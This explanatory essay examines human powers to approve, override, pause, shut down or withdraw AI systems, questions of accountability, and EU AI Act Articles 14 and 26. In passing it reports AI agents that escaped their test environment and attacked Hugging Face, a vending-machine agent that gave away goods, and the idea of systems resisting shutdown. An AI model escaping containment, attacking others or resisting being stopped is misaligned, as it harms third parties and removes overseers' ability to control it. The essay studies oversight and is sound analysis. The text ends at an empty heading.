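# Human Intervention and Shutdown as a Way of Governing AI Systems

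## What does it mean to require that a human can intervene or shut a system down?

Many laws and policy proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) require that a person be able to intervene while an AI system is running and, if necessary, shut it down. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Supporters usually argue that a person may notice and prevent a harm that the system's developers did not foresee, and that a person who could have stopped the system can be held accountable for what it did.

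A rule that a human must be able to "intervene" in an AI system is vague unless it specifies which powers the human has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring combined with intervention. Its interventions include correcting one output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone more senior, and retraining or redesigning the system. A clerk can do some of these in a few seconds, but others take an engineering team several months. It helps to distinguish five powers: approving an action beforehand, overriding a single output, pausing a running system, shutting it down, and withdrawing it from use.

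### The model and the program around it

How an AI system works determines what there is to stop. At its centre is a model, a mathematical function that developers have fitted to large amounts of data. The model only takes in information and returns an output, such as a number or a passage of text. A surrounding program, mostly ordinary software, supplies the input and acts on the output.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a system that flags benefit claims for fraud. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, say 0.8, the program suspends the payment and opens a case for an investigator. The model only produces the score. The agency chose the threshold and decided that a flag would suspend the payment rather than, for example, prompt a phone call.

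Suppose a company hands its supplier invoices to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by using other software. The agent has logins to the company's e-mail, bookkeeping and bank. The model produces text that includes requests, such as to open a message or transfer a sum. A program carries out each request under the company's login and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request, until the invoices are paid. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's mistake in a conversation often remains text on a screen, while in live software the same mistake can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer. The paper also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, if the bank login has a limit of €500, the model cannot move €5,000 through it, whatever text it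 produces.

Agents like this already exist, though some have only minor responsibilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and her co-authors stress that the problem was a whole course of conduct rather than one bad output, which makes it hard to say when an overseer (the person assigned to watch the system and intervene) should have stepped in.

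The model and the program often belong to different organisations. The developer builds the model and commonly runs it on its own servers. The deployer, here the agency or the company, runs the program that uses the model. The deployer can stop its own program without affecting the model. The developer can stop answering requests, which at once halts every customer's program that relies on the model.

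### Five powers

Approval means that an output takes effect only after a person, normally an overseer on the deployer's staff, agrees to it. The process waits for the decision, so the overseer has unlimited time in principle, but in practice the length of the queue limits it.

To override is to reject or replace one output while the system carries on with the rest. This too usually falls to the overseer, who must act in the interval between the output and its effect. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards that interval as the critical one. The interval need not be short. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that a reviewer who checks a day's decisions before release can still change each one, whereas the same check after release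 can only improve later decisions. The agency could therefore give its caseworkers a full day by posting suspension letters the next morning.

Formal authority to intervene may have little effect in practice. The EDPS notes that operators hesitate to override a system when they fear the consequences of being wrong. Some reviewers lack even formal authority. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

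A pause stops a running system but saves its state so that it can resume. Overseers can sometimes pause the system themselves and sometimes have to ask the deployer's technical staff to do it. A pause is useful when someone suspects a problem but has not yet confirmed it. It has to take effect before the next harmful action, which may be seconds away for the invoice agent and may be tomorrow's batch of letters for the benefit system.

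Shutdown stops the whole system. Because everyone who relies on the system loses it, a manager at the deployer usually makes the decision, or the developer does if it runs the model. That decision may take hours, even when carrying it out takes only a moment. Shutdown also depends, more than a pause does, on having a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it cause no further harm. It likewise depends more on the system not working against the command, a property AI researchers call corrigibility.

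Withdrawal removes a system from use in an organisation or from the market, whereas a system that a manager shuts down may be running again the next day. A deployer can retire a system, a developer can stop offering it, and a state can forbid it. States mostly act through withdrawal, by issuing an order to a developer or deployer, and the process commonly takes weeks or months. Withdrawal may not end all use of a model that has been published for download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

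| Power | Benefit-fraud system | Agent with access to company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A caseworker confirms each flag before the program suspends a payment | A clerk confirms each transfer before the program sends it to the bank |
| Override | A caseworker clears one claimant before the suspension takes effect | A clerk cancels one queued transfer; the agent continues with other invoices |
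| Pause | The agency holds all new suspensions while it investigates a sudden rise in flags | The program stops carrying out the model's requests but keeps the record of the task |
| Shutdown | The agency switches off scoring, and staff check claims by hand | The company ends the program and revokes its logins |
| Withdrawal | The agency abandons the system, or the state prohibits it | The company retires the agent, the developer stops offering it, or the state prohibits it |

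The last column does not show that actions differ in size. An agent may work through single mouse clicks or through commands that bundle many steps, and Chen and colleagues note that one such command can carry far wider authority than a click. For example, a clerk who approves "pay all outstanding invoices" pays perhaps three hundred suppliers with a single approval.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

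Regulators and engineers often describe human involvement by its position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts. A human in the loop must approve the system's action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can override, pause or shut it down. A human who can do neither is out of the loop. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) added a human-in-command approach, which concerns the system as a whole. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes this approach as shaping how people use and evaluate a system over time, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes it as having the final say over the system. It includes deciding what the system may do and whether to withdraw it.

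The phrases come from different fields, which may explain some of the confusion around them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, people supply feedback or labels for training. Of these three uses, only the one from autonomous weapons clearly involves approval.

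Baum and Laux distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role rather than by position. A process with a human in the loop yields no effective output without that person's contribution, while a process with a human on the loop runs without the person, who can redirect it. They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation from human-factors research. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the clerk is at lunch, the invoice agent's transfer waits under an approval rule but goes through under a veto rule once the time limit passes.

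One system can combine these positions. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes (in the loop) and picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to correct, so people can only adjust the braking sensitivity in advance.

Baum and Laux also argue that true oversight is always on the loop, because someone who must act for the process to run is part of the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up this point, arguing that an approval step people complete routinely provides no oversight. That seems right about routine approval, but it is a weaker objection to approval in general. A clerk who reads every transfer and refuses the bad ones prevents harm, whether or not the role is called oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both take part in the process and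 oversee it, but they worry that the person will lose critical distance.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval as the strongest and slowest form of human involvement, and as impossible by construction when an agent takes many steps over a long task. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong, since a program can hold any action until someone approves it. But someone who approves hundreds of actions a day is unlikely to be judging them carefully, and the same work recommends requiring approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as the current default, and many expected a move towards monitoring as confidence grows. One exception was a defence-surveillance case, where national law keeps lethal decisions with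 a human. The Commission concluded in 2019 that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a further line, between control and oversight. Control, as they use the word, covers operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight covers review after the event, together with policy and governance; it detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. The transfer limit on the agent's bank login is control, as are the clerk's approval and a shutdown procedure. A monthly check of the accounts is oversight. Oversight that aims at prevention still needs control behind it, since an alarm about a strange transfer achieves nothing unless somebody can hold the transfer. (Meaningful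 human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, is a more demanding standard, under which a system's behaviour must answer to human reasons.)

The distinction between oversight and control is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood discuss an "active" oversight that takes place in real time, and they also describe a factory inspector who rejects faulty parts. The inspector oversees the production line if the line and the inspection count as two systems, but is a human in the loop if they count as one. Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for halting or overriding single outputs, most of which Manheim and Homewood would call control. Legal texts tend to use "oversight" for both.

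That breadth makes a rule hard to test. Suppose a law requires "human oversight" of the invoice agent without specifying what kind. One company has a clerk approve each transfer, and another has an accountant read the log at the end of the month. An inspector would check whether the clerk acts before the bank completes the transfer, but would check what share of bad transfers the accountant finds and recovers. Unless the inspector knows which kind of oversight the law requires, she cannot fail either company. Manheim and Homewood complain that the drafters of the AI Act left this work to standards bodies, and in December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still listed the European standard on human oversight as under development.

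They propose that, for each risk, the developer or deployer record the method, when it acts, what the human does, which conditions the method depends on and how it can fail. They also suggest a crude measure that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If caseworkers review half of all flagged claims, spot 60% of the wrong flags among them and correct 90% of those they spot, the review corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, of the wrong flags. These numbers are only illustrative, but real figures of this kind would give an inspector more to check than a statement that a human is in the loop.

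For some systems, no rule, however it is drafted, can give a person a workable power to intervene in real time, because harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. Manheim and Homewood's clearest example is a car's fuel injection, which engineers govern through limits set in advance. They add that speed is not always the main obstacle. Watching a language model change code in a complex system gives little protection, because often even the system's developers do not understand what the changes will do.

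## Why would the power to stop a system make someone accountable for it?

A person who can stop a running system can sometimes prevent harm, but it is less obvious why that power should make them accountable for what the system does. Accountability is a relation between that person and somebody entitled to an explanation, and being able to stop the system does not imply that this relation exists.

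### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI governance still use this definition. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor would only be supplying information. He also does not think transparency is enough, since publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

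Suppose the welfare agency's fraud system wrongly suspends the payments of 400 families. The agency is accountable in Bovens's sense if its director must appear before a parliamentary committee that can question her, criticise the agency in public and press the minister to replace her. Posting the system's error rate on its website would make the agency transparent, but that alone would not make it accountable.

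Under this definition, the director can be accountable even if she could not have prevented the suspensions. A committee can summon her over a failure she first read about in a newspaper. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question, which philosophers call one of responsibility, and the answer depends on what she knew and controlled. Supporters of a human power to intervene want to connect accountability with responsibility, so that whoever has to answer for a system also had enough control over it to deserve the forum's judgement.

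### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody has enough control goes back at least to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and has suitable alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do and so takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle in normal use is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

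No manual can describe a learning system in this way. The programmer of a conventional program writes every instruction and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it learns as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its developers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the system keeps learning in use, its behaviour also changes after the tests. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so an error need not mean that anyone built it badly.

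Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle that learns from camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer used a sound method, and the vehicle based its decision on data it had gathered on Mars. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

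Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, even though its targeting works and its orders are clear. The programmers are not at fault if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system will make choices they did not predict anyway. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow does not expect any machine to do so. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be held responsible themselves. He holds that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for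 the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

For most systems now in use, the gap is probably narrower than these arguments suggest. The director of the welfare agency cannot foresee which honest claimants the model will flag, but she can know from tests that it will flag about one in twenty of them. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so does not establish who is responsible for one. But people often blame others for taking a known risk. Sparrow himself compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will land off target. The argument for a gap is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. For example, the invoice agent might cancel the company's fire insurance to free up cash for suppliers.

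Matthias and Sparrow both consider human supervision as a solution and doubt that it will last. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, he writes, but the machine exists because no expert is available. He also thinks supervision fails when the machine has better information than its operator or handles too many variables too quickly, such as a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem he raises for a while. He expects armies to abandon the requirement because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio link between the weapon and its overseer.

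These objections apply less to the welfare agency, which has people who can assess a claim and uses the model to save their time. If it cannot supervise the system properly, that is mostly because someone decided how many caseworkers to employ, and a forum can ask that person to explain the decision.

### From a power to an omission

Proposals for a power to intervene seldom set out in full why it would close the gap. The reasoning seems to be this:

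1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it.
2. A person who can stop a running system has control over what it does.
3. If that person lets the system run and it causes harm, they are responsible for the harm as an omission.
4. A forum can fairly require a person to explain an omission for which they are responsible, and can impose consequences.

If these premises hold, a law can make someone accountable for every system by ensuring that someone can stop it. On this view, Matthias is right that responsibility requires control, but the power to stop a system is enough control.

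That principle is plausible for blame but too strong for law in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability, under which someone must pay for a harm without being at fault, requires only a simple form of causal control. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A person can also be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a director who launches a system that nobody will be able to stop in time may be responsible for what it does.

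The weakest step in the argument is the inference that someone who can stop a system has control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The operator affects the outcome, but has too little information and too few options to control it in any sense that would justify blame. Similarly, the lawyer Arthur Sidney complains in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that US federal agencies can meet a requirement for human review with a reviewer who has too little information, expertise, time or backing to challenge anything. The power to stop a system seems to count as control only if its holder has knowledge, time, authority and a tolerable alternative.

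In July 2026, OpenAI did not know that AI agents it was testing needed to be stopped. About 1,200 of them had escaped from their test environment, and some 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI could presumably have ended its test at any point, but that power was of little use while its staff did not know about the attack. If OpenAI should have been watching the agents more closely, however, its staff may be responsible for not knowing, and anyone holding them to account would question them about the monitoring rather than about the failure to stop.

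A caseworker who has to review 400 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In that time she might notice a wrong date of birth, but she could hardly find out whether a claimant's unexplained deposit was a loan from his sister. It would be unfair to treat her as though she had considered the question and decided to let the suspension of his claim stand.

A person may also know that something is wrong and have time to act, but lack the authority. Perez had two language models from different developers code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. This split is tentative, because language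 models did the coding and judging what someone could have done in an incident involves much guesswork. But it suggests that a stop button alone would do little for systems like the agency's, where caseworkers may mainly lack permission to use it.

The person who can stop a system also needs an alternative that is not disastrous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a thought experiment in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The captain is responsible for the death because he created the choice. A shutdown can put a manager in a milder version of Jim's position. If the agency has dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand, switching off the system might leave new claimants unpaid for weeks. A manager who keeps it running for that reason should explain her decision, but whoever dismissed the staff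 has more to explain.

Even a person who meets all four conditions is not necessarily responsible for failing to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, but the man died ten days later. The passengers could see the danger, had time to act, needed no permission to press the button, and could generally press it safely. Many people would blame them morally. But nobody had given them the job of watching the escalator, and the common law generally does not require strangers to rescue each other.

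People are legally responsible for failing to act mainly when they had a duty to act. A law that requires a system to have a stop function gives many people the power to stop it, but may leave all of them free not to use that power. To create accountability, the law or the deployer has to assign a particular person to watch the system and say when that person must act.

Failing to stop a system also makes someone responsible for less than the argument suggests, because stopping it prevents only what it would have done next. If the fraud system has already suspended 400 payments by the time the manager could have noticed, she may be responsible for the suspensions that followed, but not for those 400. In Sparrow's example, the bombing is over before an overseer who only watches could judge it, so only the power to approve it beforehand would make anyone responsible for it.

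Responsibility becomes accountability only if there is a forum before which the responsible party must justify itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to six arrangements for governing AI. It rates accountability as strong for AI medical devices in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration obtains evidence from manufacturers, hears arguments in advisory committees and can issue recalls. It rates accountability as strained for the software that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer withholds information as a trade secret, and when the software makes a mistake, neither the developer nor the court system has to justify itself before any structured forum. These ratings come from a single analyst. Still, the courtroom case is informative because judges are free to reject the software's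 advisory score, yet that freedom has not obliged anyone to explain the software's errors.

The argument therefore supports a more limited claim, that a person can fairly be accountable for letting a system run if she had a duty to watch it, knew or should have known of the problem, had the time and authority to intervene, and had a reasonable alternative, provided that some forum can question her about it. How often real overseers meet these conditions is an empirical question, and the evidence on their performance is mixed at best.

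### Meaningful human control

The standard of meaningful human control is meant to include some of these conditions in the idea of control. The campaign group Article 36 used it to argue that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular with diplomats and scholars, partly because it concerned the quality of control and not just whether a person was in the loop. But its supporters had not explained in detail what made control meaningful, so engineers and legislators had little guidance.

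Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to supply the missing theory by building on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia causes what he does, but the process behind it does not respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that run partly through a machine, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, that they consider necessary.

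Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. A system can produce good results without tracking. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well but was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

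For the benefit system, suppose the agency's reason for suspending a payment is that the claimant is probably committing fraud. The system tracks that reason if two things are true of it:

- If a claimant were not committing fraud, the system would not suspend the payment.
- If a claimant were committing fraud, the system would suspend it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud. The system flags 80 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest claimants. Of the 575 people whose payments stop, only 14% are committing fraud. A developer could truthfully advertise that the system catches 80% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claimants, but the system does not track the agency's reason for stopping payments, because a flagged claimant is probably honest. The agency could fix this by changing what a flag does. If a flag only prompted a phone call, a much weaker reason would justify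 it, and a system with the same error rates might track that reason well enough.

The condition also applies when people's reasons change. If ministers decide that no family with a baby should lose its income before a hearing, the system continues to track their reasons only if somebody updates the program to match.

Tracing requires designers to build the system so that its outcomes trace back to at least one person who helps design or use it. That person has to understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In the benefit system, a wrongful suspension does not trace to the caseworker, who has 72 seconds per claim. It might trace to the director, if she knew the error rates when she set the threshold and the staffing. If the supplier concealed the error rates from her, it may trace to the supplier. If nobody at either organisation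 worked out that most flagged claimants would be honest, it traces to no one, and the system fails the condition.

Users also have some obligations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on an automatic system to avoid collisions. A pilot has to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. A caseworker could have a similar duty to report, before the system goes live, that she cannot review 400 claims a day.

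On this theory, the power to shut a system down is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators even when its operator cannot influence it, and a system with a perfectly reliable stop button can fail both conditions. The power may still help with tracking, because it gives people a crude way to bring the system's behaviour into line with their reasons when those reasons change or when they discover that the system has been relying on an irrelevant feature, such as snow in the background of an image.

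The theory has difficulties as a legal test. It leaves open whose reasons count, and a minister who wants to cut spending and a claimant who needs to pay rent will disagree about that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that someone has to set a threshold for how reliable the tracking must be, and that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. The theory seems more useful for finding fault with a design than for certifying one. An inspector could ask the agency to name the person to whom a wrongful suspension would be traced, and then test what that person knows about the system.

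### Other reasons for a human role

Accountability is only one purpose a human might serve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles, which can overlap, and argue that policymakers should decide which they want before requiring a human. The table applies five of the nine to the benefit system.

| Role | What the person does | Does a shutdown power serve it? |
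|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes a factual error, allows for an unusual situation, or counteracts a bias in the flags | Only crudely, since it ends the correct flags along with the wrong ones |
| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down in a malfunction | Yes, if staff can then process claims by hand |
| Justification | Gives the claimant reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignity | Ensures that a person, and not only a machine, deals with the claimant | Hardly; it helps only if people then take over the decisions |
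| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Only under the conditions described above |

A shutdown power mainly serves resilience. Someone who wants claimants to receive reasons, or a hearing from another person, should ask for caseworkers with enough time to approve or override individual decisions, rather than for an emergency stop. The roles can also conflict, because a caseworker trying to correct as many errors as possible needs to get through flagged cases quickly, while explaining a decision properly to one claimant might take half an hour.

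Crootof and colleagues warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm lacks some ability, such as recognising exceptional circumstances, and add a human, hoping the person will supply it. Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators instead govern the person and machine as a single system. For the welfare agency, that might mean rules on caseload, what the screen displays and how a caseworker can escalate a problem.

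### Accountability without an overseer

Critics can accept everything so far and still ask why accountability needs anyone to watch the system. The law could simply make the agency or the developer pay for wrongful suspensions, whether or not anyone was at fault. This avoids the responsibility gap, because strict liability does not require that anyone foresaw the harm or could have stopped it. It also seems fairer than blaming an individual. An order to pay compensation need not express blame, and the organisation that pays is the one that chose to use the system and benefits from it. Bovens's definition presents no obstacle, since an organisation can be the actor that explains itself and faces the consequences. (How far existing product liability rules reach AI systems is a separate matter.)

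Some replies to Sparrow take the same approach to weapons, where compensation seems inadequate. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. If a general freely accepts this responsibility, it is harder to argue that holding her to it is unfair. She also has a strong reason to refuse to deploy a weapon she does not trust. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among those who give and carry out orders. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, makes the related proposal that civilian law shift liability away from the humans in the loop and towards those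 outside it.

This reply seems right about compensation, and it largely answers the worry that nobody will be accountable. A legislator who only wanted someone to be accountable for an AI system would do better to make its deployer strictly liable than to require an overseer. The case for a power to intervene therefore has to rest on something that liability doesn't provide.

Liability by itself does not stop a harmful system. Manheim and Homewood class it among the remedies that operate after a failure. For example, a family that loses its home after three months without benefits may win compensation two years later, but not if the liable company has gone bankrupt. *Humans Outside the Loop* adds that contracts often limit the liability of the organisations that create AI products. Liability does give a company a reason to avoid harm, but the company also needs a working way to stop the system.

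A power to intervene also makes it easier to judge how badly an organisation behaved. Suppose two agencies use the same system and learn on the same day that most of their flags are wrong. One halts new suspensions that afternoon, and the other carries on for six weeks. Under strict liability, both pay for the harm they caused, and the slower agency pays more because it caused more. But a forum may also want to condemn the slower agency or dismiss its director, and for that it has to show that she knew about the errors and could have acted. Designating someone who can stop the system and must record warnings creates that evidence. Otherwise, the director can more easily say that the problem was nobody's job or that nothing could be done.

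This benefit depends on who holds the power. If a junior caseworker holds it, a company or agency may find it convenient to blame her for a failure she had little chance of preventing. It would be better to give the power to someone who also controls the conditions that make it usable. At the welfare agency, that is probably the director, who sets the threshold and staffing. The caseworkers would then have a duty to tell the director when the flags start to look wrong.

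## What do laws and policies require today?

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed legal requirements for human intervention, but Articles 14 and 26, which set it out, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 covers what the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must build, and Article 26 covers how the deployer must staff and use the system.

Both articles cover only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, or if its developer intends it for one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as access to education or the administration of justice. Annex III also includes decisions on public benefits, so the welfare agency's fraud system is probably high-risk. If an agent that pays a private company's invoices is not high-risk, as is probably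 the case, neither article requires anyone to be able to stop it.

### Article 14: what the developer must build

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

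Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, so some of the oversight may exist only as written instructions.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. For the benefit system, the five items might mean the following:

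- **(a) Understand and monitor.** Caseworkers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to notice anomalies. They should know, for example, that most of the people it flags are honest.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
- **(c) Interpret the output.** A caseworker should know whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud, which it need not.
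- **(d) Disregard, override or reverse.** A caseworker can decide not to use the system for a particular claim, reject a flag, or undo a suspension that has already taken effect.
- **(e) Intervene or interrupt.** The overseer can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can argue that its system does not need one of the items. The list also covers only what an overseer must be able to do, and Article 14 does not specify when an overseer must use the stop button.

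Item (e) is less demanding than the phrase "stop button" suggests. It requires that the overseer be able to intervene *or* interrupt, so a developer might claim that pausing single cases is enough. A "similar procedure" might be a call to the technical department. Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor specifies how a system should reach one. Suppose the agency stops its system when 400 families have already lost their payments and 40 more suspension letters are waiting to go out. Halting the scoring prevents further flags, but the 400 families are still without payments and the 40 letters may still go out. A safe state would presumably require the agency to hold those letters and have staff review the suspensions, and somebody has to plan this before the emergency.

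One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, adds that a system should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is the closest the Act's text on oversight comes to addressing a system that resists being stopped.

Two other provisions support Article 14. The developer must assess in the technical documentation what oversight measures the system needs, and must describe them to the deployer in the instructions for use. An inspector can read both documents before anyone switches the system on, but they only describe what should happen.

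The fifth paragraph contains the only rule in Article 14 that clearly puts a human in the loop. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That exception may cover many of the likely users of these systems.

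The duty to build these controls can also pass to another company. Perez notes that a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the developer's duties under the Act. The original developer may still run the underlying model on its servers, but it then only has to cooperate with the new company and give it information and reasonable technical access. The company legally required to provide a way to stop the system may therefore be less able to stop it than the original developer.

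### Article 26: how the deployer must staff and use it

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers several of the conditions that make a power to stop usable, but it does not mention time. "Support" could include a manageable caseload. However, the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and an agency that allows its caseworkers 72 seconds per claim could cite that freedom to justify the limit.

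Deployers must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the developer or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market. If the welfare agency's director learns how many of the people her system flags are honest, she very likely has reason to think it may present a risk.

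This is the Act's clearest duty to stop a running system. It falls on the organisation, which also decides whether the condition is met. Perez adds that the deployer monitors the system according to the developer's instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of discovering risks those instructions omit. Article 26 also sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

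Finally, the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. These logs may be the only record of when the warning signs appeared and how long the deployer took to react.

### Later dates, and missing guidance

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

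Systems already in use have much longer, and some may never have to comply. A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption applies to a design rather than to individual copies, so a developer that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private companies without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so if the welfare agency already has its fraud system, it has almost four years to comply.

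The Omnibus also removes AI in machinery from the Act's ordinary rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others. It sets no deadline, although its preamble says that supporting measures should be ready "in due time". A developer that follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, can presume that it complies with the law. These standards could settle questions the Act leaves open, such as how quickly a stop must take effect. Until they exist, each developer has to decide what "effectively overseen" means.

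### Does a nominal human decision count?

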